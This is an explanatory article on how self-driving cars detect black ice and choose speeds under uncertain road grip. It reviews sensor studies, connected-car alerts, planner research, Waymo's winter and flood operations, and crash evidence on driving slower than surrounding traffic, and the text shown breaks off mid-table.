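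Hariharan and colleagues, two of whom work for the tyre maker Goodyear, looked for subtler patterns in ordinary driving. They drove an electric car on winter tyres, mostly gently and on public roads, and collected about 20 hours of data on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice. Two machine-learning models classified the road surface from a few seconds of signals such as wheel speed, motor torque and acceleration. The models correctly classified 89–92% of the samples from snow or ice and 98–99% of those from dry or damp roads.

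This is much better than one would expect from conventional methods when the car is cruising. However, the test put snow and ice in a single class and excluded wet roads, so it did not test the distinction that matters most for black ice. It also excluded transitions between surfaces, such as from dry asphalt to an icy bridge. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping samples from the same drive may have been in both the training and test data, which would inflate the scores.

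The models also take time to respond. They produce ten results a second, and with 1–2% of dry samples misclassified, a display that reacted to every result would show a false alarm every five to nine seconds if the errors were evenly spread. The software therefore smooths the last 30 results, which delays the warning by around three seconds. At 100 km/h the car travels 83 m in that time and could be off a short bridge before the warning appears.

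Sensors inside the tyres could measure contact with the road more directly, but even an ideal one would detect ice only when the tyre touched it. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2021 prototype with an accelerometer in the tread that told dry roads from wet ones with about 95% accuracy in controlled experiments, but that result does not cover ice. Such sensors also need power inside a rotating wheel. To save their batteries, some take readings only about once a second, or once every 28 m at 100 km/h.

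### Reports from other cars

A measurement of black ice can warn other cars even if it comes too late for the car that made it. Volkswagen Group cars measure the slip between tyre and road and within seconds send the values to a central platform, which passes warnings to other cars. *Connected fleet reveals invisible black ice hotspots* (2026), from the group's software company, CARIAD, describes more than two million connected cars monitoring German roads this way during the icy winter of 2026.

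Suppose a connected car slips on the bridge while another is 30 seconds behind it at 100 km/h. Even if the first car takes three seconds to detect the ice and the warning takes another five to arrive, the second car will still be about 600 m from the ice when it receives the warning. That is much farther away than any sensor aimed at the road ahead can detect ice.

CARIAD counted about 2.54 million slipperiness alerts in Germany between 1 December and 31 January, seven times as many as in the same months a year earlier. The rate also varied within cities. In Berlin, some eastern districts had more than 30 alerts per 100,000 km driven, while Spandau in the west had fewer than 10. This supports CARIAD's argument that a weather warning for a whole region is too broad. But the count doesn't measure how many alerts were correct or how much ice the cars missed, and CARIAD doesn't report either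 figure.

A lack of alerts is also weak evidence that a road is dry. Perhaps no connected car has crossed the bridge since it froze, or one has crossed too gently for its tyres to slip. Two million cars would be about one in 25 of the cars in Germany. At that rate, if 60 cars an hour cross the bridge in the early morning, a connected car comes along every 25 minutes on average. Ice can form between those cars, and an alert can remain in force after the ice has melted.

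Connected cars are therefore most useful on busy roads and least useful to the first driver on a quiet road. Cheap equipment could fill some of the gaps in coverage. Zhu and colleagues describe a system that uses a smartphone and a $20 adapter to compare wheel speed with the car's actual motion. It detected skids on snowy roads in Buffalo, New York, but it can identify a slippery road only after a car has skidded there.

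### Weather stations and forecasts

A road weather station can monitor a bridge even when no traffic is crossing. The station measures air temperature, humidity and precipitation, and may also have a sensor in the pavement or a roadside infrared sensor aimed at it. Utah already combines data from stations and connected cars to warn vehicles approaching slippery spots. A station on the bridge in the example could warn a car that is still kilometres away.

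A station's pavement sensor usually measures a single spot, so it may miss ice in the next lane and is an even poorer guide to conditions on a shaded bridge several kilometres away. Zhu and colleagues propose thermal cameras partly because each one can cover several lanes. Road authorities can also put equipment where ice is most likely, such as on bridges and steep slopes, but they can't cover every shaded bend.

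Forecasting models estimate the temperature of the pavement between stations by adding up the heat it gains from the sun and the ground and subtracting the heat it loses to the air and the sky. If the estimate is below freezing and the surface is moist, ice is likely. Air temperature is a poor substitute for pavement temperature. According to *A Novel Concrete-Based Sensor for Detection of Ice and Water on Roads and Bridges*, black ice can form when the weather suddenly warms after a long cold spell and moist air meets pavement that is still below freezing.

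Black ice often forms close to 0 °C, so even a one-degree error in the estimated surface temperature can make a forecast model predict water instead of ice, or ice instead of water. The model may also leave out local details, such as a leaking drain or a tree that shades one end of a bridge. A forecast is therefore more useful for showing where ice is plausible than for confirming that it is there.

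A forecast of where ice is more likely makes a sensor's alarm more credible. Suppose a sensor detects ice on 99% of icy stretches of road and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. If only one stretch in 1,000 is icy, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false. If the car uses the sensor only where the forecast gives a one-in-ten chance of ice, more than nine out of ten alarms will be correct.

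### Warning distance and braking distance

A car that detects ice in advance can brake on the dry road before it. At a grip of 0.1, the car could stop within 63 m from speeds of up to 38 km/h. Slowing from 100 km/h to 38 km/h on the dry road takes about 56 m if it brakes hard and 179 m if it brakes gently at 2 m/s², including half a second to react in each case. A car that detects the ice only through its tyres would need about 340 m of braking on the ice to slow by the same amount.

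The table shows how fast the car would be going when it reached the ice. The distances for radar, near-infrared and the cameras with lidar are the ranges at which researchers tested or trained the systems. Only the radar test included thin ice as a separate class. The last three rows assume that the report or forecast is correct.

| Source of warning | Warning distance | Speed at the ice after hard braking (56 m needed) | Speed at the ice after gentle braking (179 m needed) |
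|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-slip software | None; warns about 83 m after the ice begins | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Laboratory radar | 0.17 m | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Near-infrared sensor | 3–5 m | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Colour and thermal cameras with lidar | Up to 50 m | 52 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Connected car 30 seconds ahead | About 600 m | 38 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Weather station on the bridge | Potentially kilometres | 38 km/h | 38 km/h |
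| Surface-temperature forecast | Potentially the whole route | 38 km/h | 38 km/h |

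## Choosing a speed when the grip is uncertain

Sensors and forecasts will often give the car only a probability that the bridge is icy, and it has to use that probability to choose a speed. Suppose the chance of ice is 5% and the car can confirm that the next 63 m of road are clear. It can stop within that distance from 100 km/h if the bridge is dry (a grip of 0.8), but only from about 38 km/h if it is icy (0.1).

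### Worst grip, likeliest grip or a capped risk

A planner that assumes the worst grip crosses the bridge at 38 km/h. It can always stop at that speed, but 19 times out of 20 the bridge is dry and the traffic behind is doing 112 km/h. Its designers also have to decide what the worst grip is. Koopman and colleagues allowed for braking as weak as 0.05 g, and at that grip the car would have to slow to about 27 km/h.

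If the planner assumes the likeliest grip, the car crosses the bridge at 100 km/h. This causes no trouble the 19 times out of 20 that the bridge is dry, but on ice the car would hit a stationary car 63 m ahead at nearly full speed. The planner would choose the same speed at any probability of ice below one half. Using the average grip of 0.765 hardly helps, because it matches neither surface and still allows 98 km/h.

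The third option is to cap the probability of being unable to stop, which engineers call a chance constraint. The planner picks the highest speed v for which:

P(d(v, μ) > D) ≤ ε

Here d is the stopping distance, D is the length of clear road, and ε is the risk the designers tolerate. In the example, the probability of being unable to stop is zero up to 38 km/h, 5% from there to 100 km/h, and 100% above that. A tolerance of 1% therefore limits the car to 38 km/h, while a tolerance of 10% allows 100 km/h.

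No tolerance produces an intermediate speed. If the designers choose 5%, a change in the forecast chance of ice from 4.9% to 5.1% cuts the car's speed by 62 km/h, and a planner that recalculates several times a second could make the car alternately brake and accelerate as the estimate fluctuates. The jump would be smaller if the bridge's grip could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, but on a clear, cold morning the bridge is probably either dry or icy.

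A 10% tolerance leads to crashes on far fewer than 10% of crossings, because the car crashes only if the road is both icy and blocked. If the road is blocked on one crossing in 10,000, a 5% chance of ice means a crash on about one crossing in 200,000. But a fleet that made 10,000 such crossings every cold morning would have a crash at nearly full speed about every 20 mornings.

### How hard the car would hit

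The chance constraint treats every failure to stop as equally bad. A car that begins braking on the ice 63 m before an obstacle hits it at about 12 km/h if it was travelling at 40 km/h, and at about 94 km/h if it was travelling at 100 km/h. Both initial speeds carry the same 5% risk of failing to stop, so a tolerance that permits one also permits the other.

A planner can take severity into account by choosing the speed with the lowest expected cost:

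C(v) = T(v) + p·q·H(v_hit)

T is the cost of the time spent crossing, p is the chance of ice, and q is the chance that something blocks the road. H is the harm done by a collision at v_hit, the speed at which the car would hit the obstacle if the road were icy. A fuller version would add the risk a slow car creates for traffic behind it.

The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that harm is proportional to the energy of the impact. The value of time is set so that 38 km/h is the best speed once ice is at least 17% likely. That value is arbitrary, but with any other, the best speed would change in the same gradual way at different probabilities.

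| Chance of ice | Worst grip | Likeliest grip | Risk capped at 1% | Risk capped at 10% | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38 km/h | 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 2% | 38 km/h | 100 km/h | 38 km/h | 100 km/h | 79 km/h |
| 5% | 38 km/h | 100 km/h | 38 km/h | 100 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 20% | 38 km/h | 100 km/h | 38 km/h | 38 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 60% | 38 km/h | 38 km/h | 38 km/h | 38 km/h | 38 km/h |

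Weighing the harm removes the jump, but someone has to decide how many seconds of travel time to trade for each injury avoided. Kinetic energy is also a poor measure of harm to pedestrians. By the World Health Organization's figure, their risk of death rises nearly sixfold between 30 and 44 km/h, while the energy only about doubles.

A simpler compromise is to limit the severity of a collision directly. Designers could require that, wherever ice is plausible, a collision on it would happen at no more than 30 km/h. With 63 m of clear road, that allows a driving speed of about 48 km/h. The rule needs a threshold for "plausible" but not an exact probability, and an inspector could test it.

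### Three recent planners

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network that describes images in words, to classify the road surface. Every two seconds, the model labels the surface in the front camera's image as dry, wet or snowy, and a table converts the label into a grip of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The model also labels the weather and the light, and the software uses these two labels to work out how reliably the car can perceive the road ahead.

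These values set limits that the controller must respect 20 times a second. One is the RSS following distance, with the car's assumed braking reduced to what the surface allows and extra room added in poor visibility. Another is a shared budget for braking and steering:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here a_x is the car's acceleration or braking along the road and a_y is its sideways acceleration in a bend. Because the controller looks ahead along the road, a lower μ makes it slow down before a bend.

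On simulated snow with no car ahead, the adaptive system completed all 18 runs, at an average of 44 km/h. Two other controllers, one with limits fixed for a dry road and one with no such limits, each completed 6 of 18. They succeeded only at the lowest speed on each of two maps and slid out of the lane at every higher speed. In a harder test, a car ahead braked to a stop on snow. The adaptive system again completed every run. The controller with fixed limits and an earlier one guided by a vision-language model each completed half, and the controller without limits completed 5.6%.

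Yang and colleagues also switched off each adjustment in turn. On snow, the car completed every braking test with only the grip adjustment, but half of them with only the visibility adjustment. The snow results therefore depend on a correct label. The planner treats that label as certain, so it plans for the most likely grip.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, limit the risk instead. Their controller estimates the probability that the car will stay within a permitted distance of the lane's centre over a future period, and allows only actions that keep this probability at 90% or higher. In 30 simulations on ice with a grip of 0.2 to 0.4, it met this requirement however far ahead it planned, while two other controllers fell short when they planned only a few steps ahead.

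The software revises its estimate of grip with each measurement:

μ_new = (s²·μ_old + σ²·M)/(s² + σ²)

M is the measured grip, s is the typical error of a measurement, and σ is the uncertainty of the old estimate. Suppose the car's old estimate is 0.9 and it measures 0.35. If σ is 0.3 and s is 0.05, one measurement brings the estimate down to about 0.36. If σ is 0.05 and s is 0.3, the estimate falls only to about 0.89, and after 36 such measurements it is still only halfway to 0.35. Wrongly estimating that the road is dry is therefore much more dangerous when σ is small than when it is large.

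Passengers could cause some of this overconfidence, because the system also accepts instructions in ordinary language. In one test, users wrongly described an icy road as dry, and the starting estimates of grip were between 0.82 and 0.90. Measurements lowered the estimates to about 0.35, and the car stayed safe in 94–100% of the runs.

In *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) estimate grip from the way tyre force changes with slip. They simulated a lap of a 2.4 km track where grip varied between stretches and fell as low as 0.3. They compared their controller with three others that each used a fixed grip value.

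| Assumed grip | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (dry) | Crashed after 200 m |
| 0.6 (wet) | Crashed after 262 m |
| 0.3 (ice) | Finished in 202.7 s |
| Continually updated, starting at 1.0 | Finished in 153.2 s |

A fixed assumption of too much grip led to a crash, and a fixed assumption of worst-case grip added 32% to the lap time. The adaptive controller avoided both problems, even though it started by assuming a dry road and reached the slipperiest stretch after only 23 m.

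### What the simulations leave out

The most serious omission is the possibility of a wrong label for the surface. The vision-language model in *VLM-CASE* labelled the surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, but those images came from the same simulator as its training images, with snow painted onto the road. Before that training, it was right in about 84%. It has no label for ice, so it would have to label black ice as wet or dry. If it labelled the ice as wet, the car would assume a grip of 0.4 and could approach at 73 km/h with 63 m of clear road. On ice with a grip of 0.1, the car would still be going more than 60 km/h when it hit an obstacle at the end of those 63 m.

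Almkvist, David and colleagues (2023) warn in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Cold Climates* that the same mistake may occur with real dashboard cameras. A planner could reduce the danger by treating "wet" on a freezing morning as possibly wet and possibly icy. This would require the model to report a probability for each condition instead of a single label.

The label may also arrive late. The model takes about 1.2 seconds to process an image, so a surface that comes into view just after one image is taken could take 3.2 seconds to affect the car's limits. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 88 m in that time.

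The guarantee that Wang and colleagues prove holds only if the car starts with a probability of safety above the required level, which it may not do if it reaches the icy bridge at 100 km/h. The software also calculates that probability from its estimate of grip, so the probability can be high when the estimate is wrong. Wang and colleagues represent the estimate with a bell curve, which suits a road of roughly known grip but not a bridge that is either dry or icy. A bell curve with the same average and spread as the 5% example puts the chance of a grip below 0.2 at about one in 10,000.

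In simulation, Zhou and colleagues measure grip by driving a car as fast as the track allows. A robotaxi with a passenger would not drive that way, so it would seldom get such measurements. The researchers' software also can't estimate a grip below 0.2, so on the slipperiest ice its estimate would be at least twice the actual grip.

### Braking after the car is on the ice

If the car detects the ice only through its tyres, the obvious response of braking hard can cause a skid. Software still set for a dry road may command several times the braking force that the ice allows. Without antilock brakes, the wheels would then lock and slide. Locked front wheels can't steer the car, and if the rear wheels lock first, the car tends to spin.

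Antilock brakes keep the wheels turning by repeatedly releasing and reapplying brake pressure, but they can't add grip. By the formula for how braking and steering share grip, braking with half the available grip leaves 87% of it for steering, and braking with 90% leaves only 44%. A gust of wind or a slight bend may then make the car leave its lane. If the wheels on one side are on dry asphalt, hard braking also pulls the car towards that side.

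On a short patch of ice, hard braking achieves little. A car doing 100 km/h crosses a 30 m bridge in just over a second, and the hardest braking at a grip of 0.1 would take off about 4 km/h. If the road ahead is clear, the car should stop accelerating, hold its line with small steering movements, and wait for dry road before slowing much. An electric car also has to limit regenerative braking, because its motor slows the driven wheels when drive power is cut. On a longer stretch of ice, the car should brake gently and keep most of its grip for steering. Stability control, which brakes individual wheels, can help correct a spin as it begins.

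The planner has to change its limits gradually too. When the tyre force stops rising with slip as expected, Zhou and colleagues' controller stops learning from those measurements, because they no longer fit its tyre model. It then lowers its estimate of grip in steps. An abrupt cut could leave the car already outside its new limits, with no plan that satisfied them, but lowering the estimate too slowly would let the planner keep relying on grip that isn't there.

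If something is blocking the road and the car can't steer around it, the car should brake as hard as the antilock system allows, because reducing the speed of the collision matters more than keeping full steering.

### Waymo's winter driving

Waymo is the main example of a robotaxi company entering snowy cities. At the start of December 2026, Denver was its northernmost service area, while Tesla's robotaxis served only Texas and Florida, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

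Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Each car shares what it finds with others in the city. Waymo also practises losing traction on ice at closed test sites. The announcement doesn't include the software's accuracy at recognising ice or the speeds it chooses, so outsiders can't tell which of the rules in the table the software resembles.

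By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including in upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. That was enough to develop the software but far too few miles to measure its crash rate, since American drivers average roughly half a million miles per crash reported to the police. Testing continued that winter. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) quotes the company on lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Waymo's own footage showed its cars on slushy streets in six places. In the Philadelphia footage, the car had a driver aboard and the street was freshly ploughed.

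Waymo began offering public rides in Denver in September 2026. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* calls the city an important testing ground because of its winters. In late November, Waymo was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A service that operates in a snowy city may therefore still close when it snows.

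Waymo's Denver rides use city streets, and the company has suspended commercial freeway rides in every city (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). This avoids the most dangerous speeds, but a car travelling at 40 km/h still needs about 68 m to stop when the grip is 0.1.

Denver police had dealt with four crashes involving Waymo cars by November, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. All four were minor, and the police did not consider Waymo at fault in any. A city official also said Waymo cars had driven into active paving work, including wet asphalt. This record provides very little evidence about driving on ice, because it covers 60 cars and only a few months of service, mostly before winter.

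In January 2026, forecasters predicted a severe ice storm in Atlanta, with up to an inch of ice, and officials asked drivers to stay off the roads. The day before the storm, Waymo had not changed its service but said it would adjust as necessary, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). May Mobility, whose local robotaxis carried a standby operator, said it would suspend rides if needed.

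### When to refuse to drive

Floods in 2026 showed how hard it is to withdraw a fleet in time. In May, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded Atlanta street before the National Weather Service issued a warning, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that a month earlier, floodwater swept another empty car into a creek in San Antonio, which led to a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles. Waymo responded partly by restricting access to areas prone to flash floods. Black ice can also form without an official warning, so cars may already be driving on it if the fleet waits for a warning before withdrawing them.

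Stopping on the road is often worse than staying at the depot. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes Waymo cars blocking flooded streets on 18 November, the day the company suspended service. The following Monday, Waymo paused service at 4 a.m. because storms were forecast. On ice, a stopped car may also be hit by vehicles that can't stop, and on a steep slope it may slide even with its wheels locked.

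A fleet therefore has to leave the roads before they freeze. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company told its cars to pull over and park during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, then brought them back to depots in waves. In an ice storm, the last wave would return over the worst roads unless the company began the procedure hours earlier.

Refusing trips also has drawbacks, especially if it happens on every cold morning. Passengers who can't get a robotaxi may drive themselves, perhaps on worse tyres. Almkvist and colleagues calculate that a dashboard camera combined with an air-temperature sensor would catch 93% of slippery occasions, but with a false-warning rate of 73%. Many roads below freezing were merely wet, because road crews had treated them. A model that calculated the road's surface temperature had a true positive rate of 94%,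 compared with 67% for the air sensor.

If only one bridge on the route may be icy, the car can usually slow down or take another route. Refusing the trip makes sense when ice is likely along much of the route and the car can't tell it from water, or when the route includes slopes where the car could not stop. It also makes sense when other drivers are sliding, since they could hit the car even if it drives slowly. The car should normally refuse the trip if officials have asked people to stay off the roads, as in Atlanta, because a robotaxi that gets stuck may block an ambulance.

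A driver assistance system can hand control to the driver, but it should do so, or stay switched off, while the car is still on dry road. If it hands over only after the tyres slip, the driver has a second or two to work out why the car is sliding.

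## Whether driving slower than other traffic causes crashes

A car driving at 100 km/h in traffic moving at 112 km/h is 12 km/h slower than the vehicles behind it. If it slows to 38 km/h because a bridge may be icy, the difference grows to 74 km/h. The case for keeping pace with traffic depends on the claim that such differences cause crashes.

A slow car could be more likely to crash, or it could cause crashes between other vehicles, for example when one swerves to pass it. The safest speed overall also depends on the average speed of traffic, so neither possibility is enough to determine it. A car that keeps to the limit could have a slightly higher risk of a minor rear-end collision and still make the road safer by slowing other traffic.

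### Solomon's curve

The belief that slow drivers are dangerous comes largely from an American study, *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964). It compared the speeds of nearly 10,000 drivers who had been in crashes with those of 290,000 drivers in ordinary traffic. The study covered 600 miles (970 km) of main rural roads in 11 states, almost none of them freeways. For each range of speeds, Solomon divided the number of vehicles in crashes by the total distance that vehicles travelled at those speeds.

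| Daytime speed | Vehicles in crashes per 100 million vehicle-miles | People injured per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 22 mph or less (up to 35 km/h) | 43,238 | 10,161 |
| 23–32 mph (37–51 km/h) | 1,147 | 329 |
| 38–42 mph (61–68 km/h) | 223 | 59 |
| 48–52 mph (77–84 km/h) | 127 | 56 |
| 58–62 mph (93–100 km/h) | 95 | 53 |
| 63–72 mph (101–116 km/h) | 84 | 58 |
| 73 mph or more (from 117 km/h) | 139 | 175 |

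The average speed was 52 mph (84 km/h). Solomon plotted the crash rate against how far above or below the average speed on the same road each driver was traveling, and found a U-shaped curve. The rate was lowest at or slightly above the average and rose in both directions.

The slow end of the curve is doubtful. Vehicles doing 22 mph or less accounted for about 0.1% of daytime driving but 20% of the vehicles in crashes. Few people cruise at that speed on an open rural highway, so many of these vehicles were probably turning off the road or had just pulled onto it. The roads had about four junctions and two business entrances for every three miles. Solomon accepted that up to half of the crashes at 10–30 mph might have happened at junctions, but argued that removing them would not change the basic pattern. Halving the top figure in the table still leaves it far above the rest.

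But the estimate of the distance driven at low speed is probably wrong too. Solomon measured ordinary traffic at sites chosen to avoid anything that slowed vehicles down. A driver who passed a site at normal speed and slowed for a driveway a mile later would count as slow only if they crashed there. If the true share of driving at these speeds was 1% instead of 0.1%, the crash rate would be a tenth as high.

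The speeds of the crashed vehicles are also uncertain, because police officers or the drivers themselves estimated them for accident reports. About 21% of the reports had no estimate, and Solomon filled these gaps using other facts about the driver and vehicle. Drivers who had been speeding had a reason to understate their speed, which would make slow driving look more dangerous than it was.

Even if the curve is right, it is weak evidence that driving slightly slower than the traffic injures more people. Between about 40 and 70 mph, the number of people injured per mile hardly changed with speed. Slower vehicles crashed more often, but their crashes were less severe.

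Solomon's figures on rear-end collisions support the same conclusion. In about a third of two-car rear-end collisions, the cars' speeds had differed by at least 30 mph (48 km/h), compared with about 1% of pairs of cars in normal traffic. Differences under 20 mph (32 km/h) accounted for 53% of the collisions but 93% of the pairs in normal traffic. Among vehicles doing 112 km/h, a car doing 100 km/h differs by only 12 km/h, while one doing 38 km/h differs by 74 km/h. Solomon's evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about slowing sharply for ice than about keeping to the limit.

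Brenac, Perrin and colleagues (2015) list two later studies that also produced U-shaped curves. One, by Julie Cirillo in 1968, covered about 2,000 vehicles on interstate highways, where nobody turns into driveways. But according to EPFL Graph Search, it looked at crashes involving two or more vehicles, which leaves out drivers who run off the road alone. Such crashes made up half of the total at 80 mph in Solomon's data.

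### The Adelaide studies

Researchers in Adelaide, South Australia, later measured speeds much more carefully. For *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), Kloeden, McLean, Moore and Ponte examined the scenes of casualty crashes in 60 km/h zones and used computer reconstruction to work out how fast 151 cars had been going. They then used a laser speed gun to measure 604 other cars going in the same direction at the same places, at the same time of day and on the same day of the week. They compared only free travelling speeds, which leaves out cars that were slowing to turn or pulling out into traffic.

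The risk of a casualty crash doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, so a car doing 70 had about four times the risk of one doing 60. *Reanalysis of travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and Glonek, 2002) applied a different statistical model to the same data and got roughly the same result.

*Travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement* (Kloeden, Ponte and McLean, 2001) combined the urban work with a second study on rural roads with limits of 80 km/h or more. Crash risk rose steeply at high speeds there too. The summary of the rural study reports no evidence of a U-shaped curve, in which slower vehicles would also be at greater risk.

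These studies are better evidence than Solomon's because they measured the speeds of ordinary traffic where each crash happened and excluded turning cars. They are weakest for very slow cars because they included so few. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) reports that 29 of the 234 cars doing about 60 km/h in the urban sample had crashed. The slowest group contained four cars, none of which had crashed. If cars that slow were as risky as cars doing 60, there would still be a 59% chance that none of the four had crashed.

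Elvik and colleagues also accept two criticisms of the Adelaide study by the researcher Ezra Hauer. The study did not control for differences between drivers, so some of the extra risk at high speed may come from the kind of person who drives fast. This matters for self-driving cars, because raising a car's programmed speed does not make it drive more recklessly in other ways. Hauer also objected that the odds ratio, the statistic used in the study, can exaggerate risk. Elvik and colleagues recalculated the results without it, and the risk still rose with speed, though perhaps a little less steeply than in studies of average speed.

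### How average speed affects everyone

Changes to speed limits show what happens when all the traffic on a road becomes faster or slower. The Swedish researcher Nilsson summarised the effect in what engineers call the power model:

Y₁ = Y₀ · (V₁/V₀)ⁿ

Here Y₀ and Y₁ are the numbers of crashes before and after the change, and V₀ and V₁ are the average speeds. Nilsson reasoned from the physics of collisions, in which energy rises with the square of speed. The exponent n is 2 for all injury crashes, 3 for those that kill or seriously injure someone, and 4 for fatal crashes. It increases with severity because higher speed makes crashes more frequent and more harmful.

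With an exponent of 4, a 10% rise in average speed means about 46% more fatal crashes, since 1.1⁴ is 1.46. More recent estimates of the exponent are higher. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, gives a best estimate of 4.6 for deaths, which implies 55% more. Elvik and colleagues estimate 5.5 for deaths, or 69% more, and 3.9 for injury crashes, or 45% more.

Elvik and colleagues based those figures on 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, all from studies with some data from after 2000. They used only cases where an authority had changed the speed limit or its enforcement, and left out speed humps and similar measures because altering the road could affect safety in other ways. On 631 km of Danish roads where the limit rose from 110 to 130 km/h, for example, the average speed rose only from 118.1 to 121.4 km/h, but injury crashes increased by 20%. Not every case fits this pattern;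 on one group of Israeli roads, traffic became slightly slower but injury crashes increased by 12%.

The power model assumes that a 10% rise has the same effect at any starting speed. Elvik and colleagues also fitted an exponential model, in which the effect depends on the number of km/h added:

Y₁ = Y₀ · e^(β(V₁ − V₀))

Their estimates of β are 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury crashes. Both models fit the data very well overall, but they give quite different results for particular roads.

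| Average speed before a 10% rise | Extra deaths, power model | Extra deaths, exponential model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 69% | 27% |
| 50 km/h | 69% | 49% |
| 90 km/h | 69% | 105% |

The exponential model may be more accurate in towns. *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, an earlier review of 115 studies, concluded that a change in speed has less effect on road safety in urban areas than in rural ones.

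If all the traffic in the example slowed from 112 to 100 km/h, the power model predicts 46% fewer deaths and the exponential model 62% fewer. These predictions are less reliable than those for slower traffic, because the exponents are most reliable when traffic starts at 95 km/h or less. Above that speed, the estimates became implausibly large. For example, they would mean that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h almost eliminates deaths.

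A single car keeping pace with traffic hardly changes the average speed, but a default setting in a large fleet could change it measurably. *Speed and speeding* (Van den Berghe, van Schagen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission, cites an estimate that cutting average speed by 1 km/h on all EU roads would save more than 2,000 lives a year.

### Speed dispersion

Speed dispersion is how widely the speeds of vehicles on the same road differ. Charles Lave, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, argued that it matters more than speed itself. He made the case in *Speeding, coordination, and the 55 m.p.h. limit* (1985) and in an appendix to a National Academy of Sciences report on the national 55 mph (89 km/h) limit. According to Reason's *Deep-Six 55* (1985), Lave found in the appendix that fatality rates were significantly related to the variance of speeds but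 not to speed.

Lave later put it more bluntly in Access Magazine: "Variance kills, not speed." On this view, speed differences lead to more overtaking, and a good limit is one that people will obey. The journal that published Lave's original paper also published a comment by Snyder (1989) and a reply by Lave (1989), both under the same title as the paper.

One weakness of the argument is that the same national limit applied everywhere, so average speeds probably differed too little for their effect to show. A statistical link between the spread of speeds and deaths also doesn't show which drivers are responsible, because a few cars doing 130 km/h in traffic averaging 112 km/h widen the spread as much as the same number doing 94 km/h.

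Dispersion would in fact be linked to crashes even if slow cars were perfectly safe. Suppose that a car's risk is proportional to e^(βv), so that slower is always safer, and that speeds follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. The average risk is then proportional to:

e^(βm + β²s²/2)

With a β of 0.06, cutting the standard deviation of speeds from 10 to 5 km/h reduces injury crashes by about 13% if the average speed stays the same. The benefit comes from having fewer very fast cars, because a car far above the average speed adds more risk than a car equally far below it takes away.

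In the *Access Magazine* article, Lave also calculated that raising the limit on rural interstates to 65 mph (105 km/h), as 40 US states did from 1987, lowered their statewide fatality rates by 3.4–5.1%. Lave attributed this mainly to police being able to spend less time catching speeders on the safest roads, and to drivers moving to those roads from more dangerous ones. In 1983, rural interstates took up 29% of patrol hours but accounted for only 9% of deaths. If Lave was right about the cause, the fall in deaths is not evidence that dispersion is dangerous.

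A later and more relevant study, of motorways in and around London, found that crashes increased by 0.3% when speed differences increased by 1% and average speed stayed the same, according to Van den Berghe and colleagues. This supports the idea that speed differences matter on motorways, but it doesn't separate the effect of slow vehicles from that of fast ones.

### Robotaxis hit from behind

If keeping to the limit is dangerous, we would expect other vehicles to rear-end robotaxis that do it often. The early record is hard to interpret because, from 2014, California required companies testing driverless cars to report any crash with property damage, however slight. Reports on Google's prototypes could therefore include small bumps that a human driver would never have mentioned to the police.

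Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed this problem in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the official description of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They then compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas. Per mile driven, the Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven vehicles and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

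The difference between these two figures also explains why robotaxis can seem prone to being hit from behind. Human drivers hit others from behind about as often as others hit them. If robotaxis hit others 91% less often and are hit 40% less often, being hit makes up about 87% of their remaining rear-end collisions, even though both kinds are rarer.

This is good evidence that keeping to the limit doesn't greatly increase the risk of a crash on city streets, where many of the drivers around Waymo's cars were speeding. It can't rule out a small increase, because Waymo's cars may brake more smoothly or signal more consistently than people do, and might be hit even less often if they kept pace with traffic. The comparison also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report, and it leaves out freeways.

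The circumstances of the collisions suggest that low cruising speed is a minor cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes from behind |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
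| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
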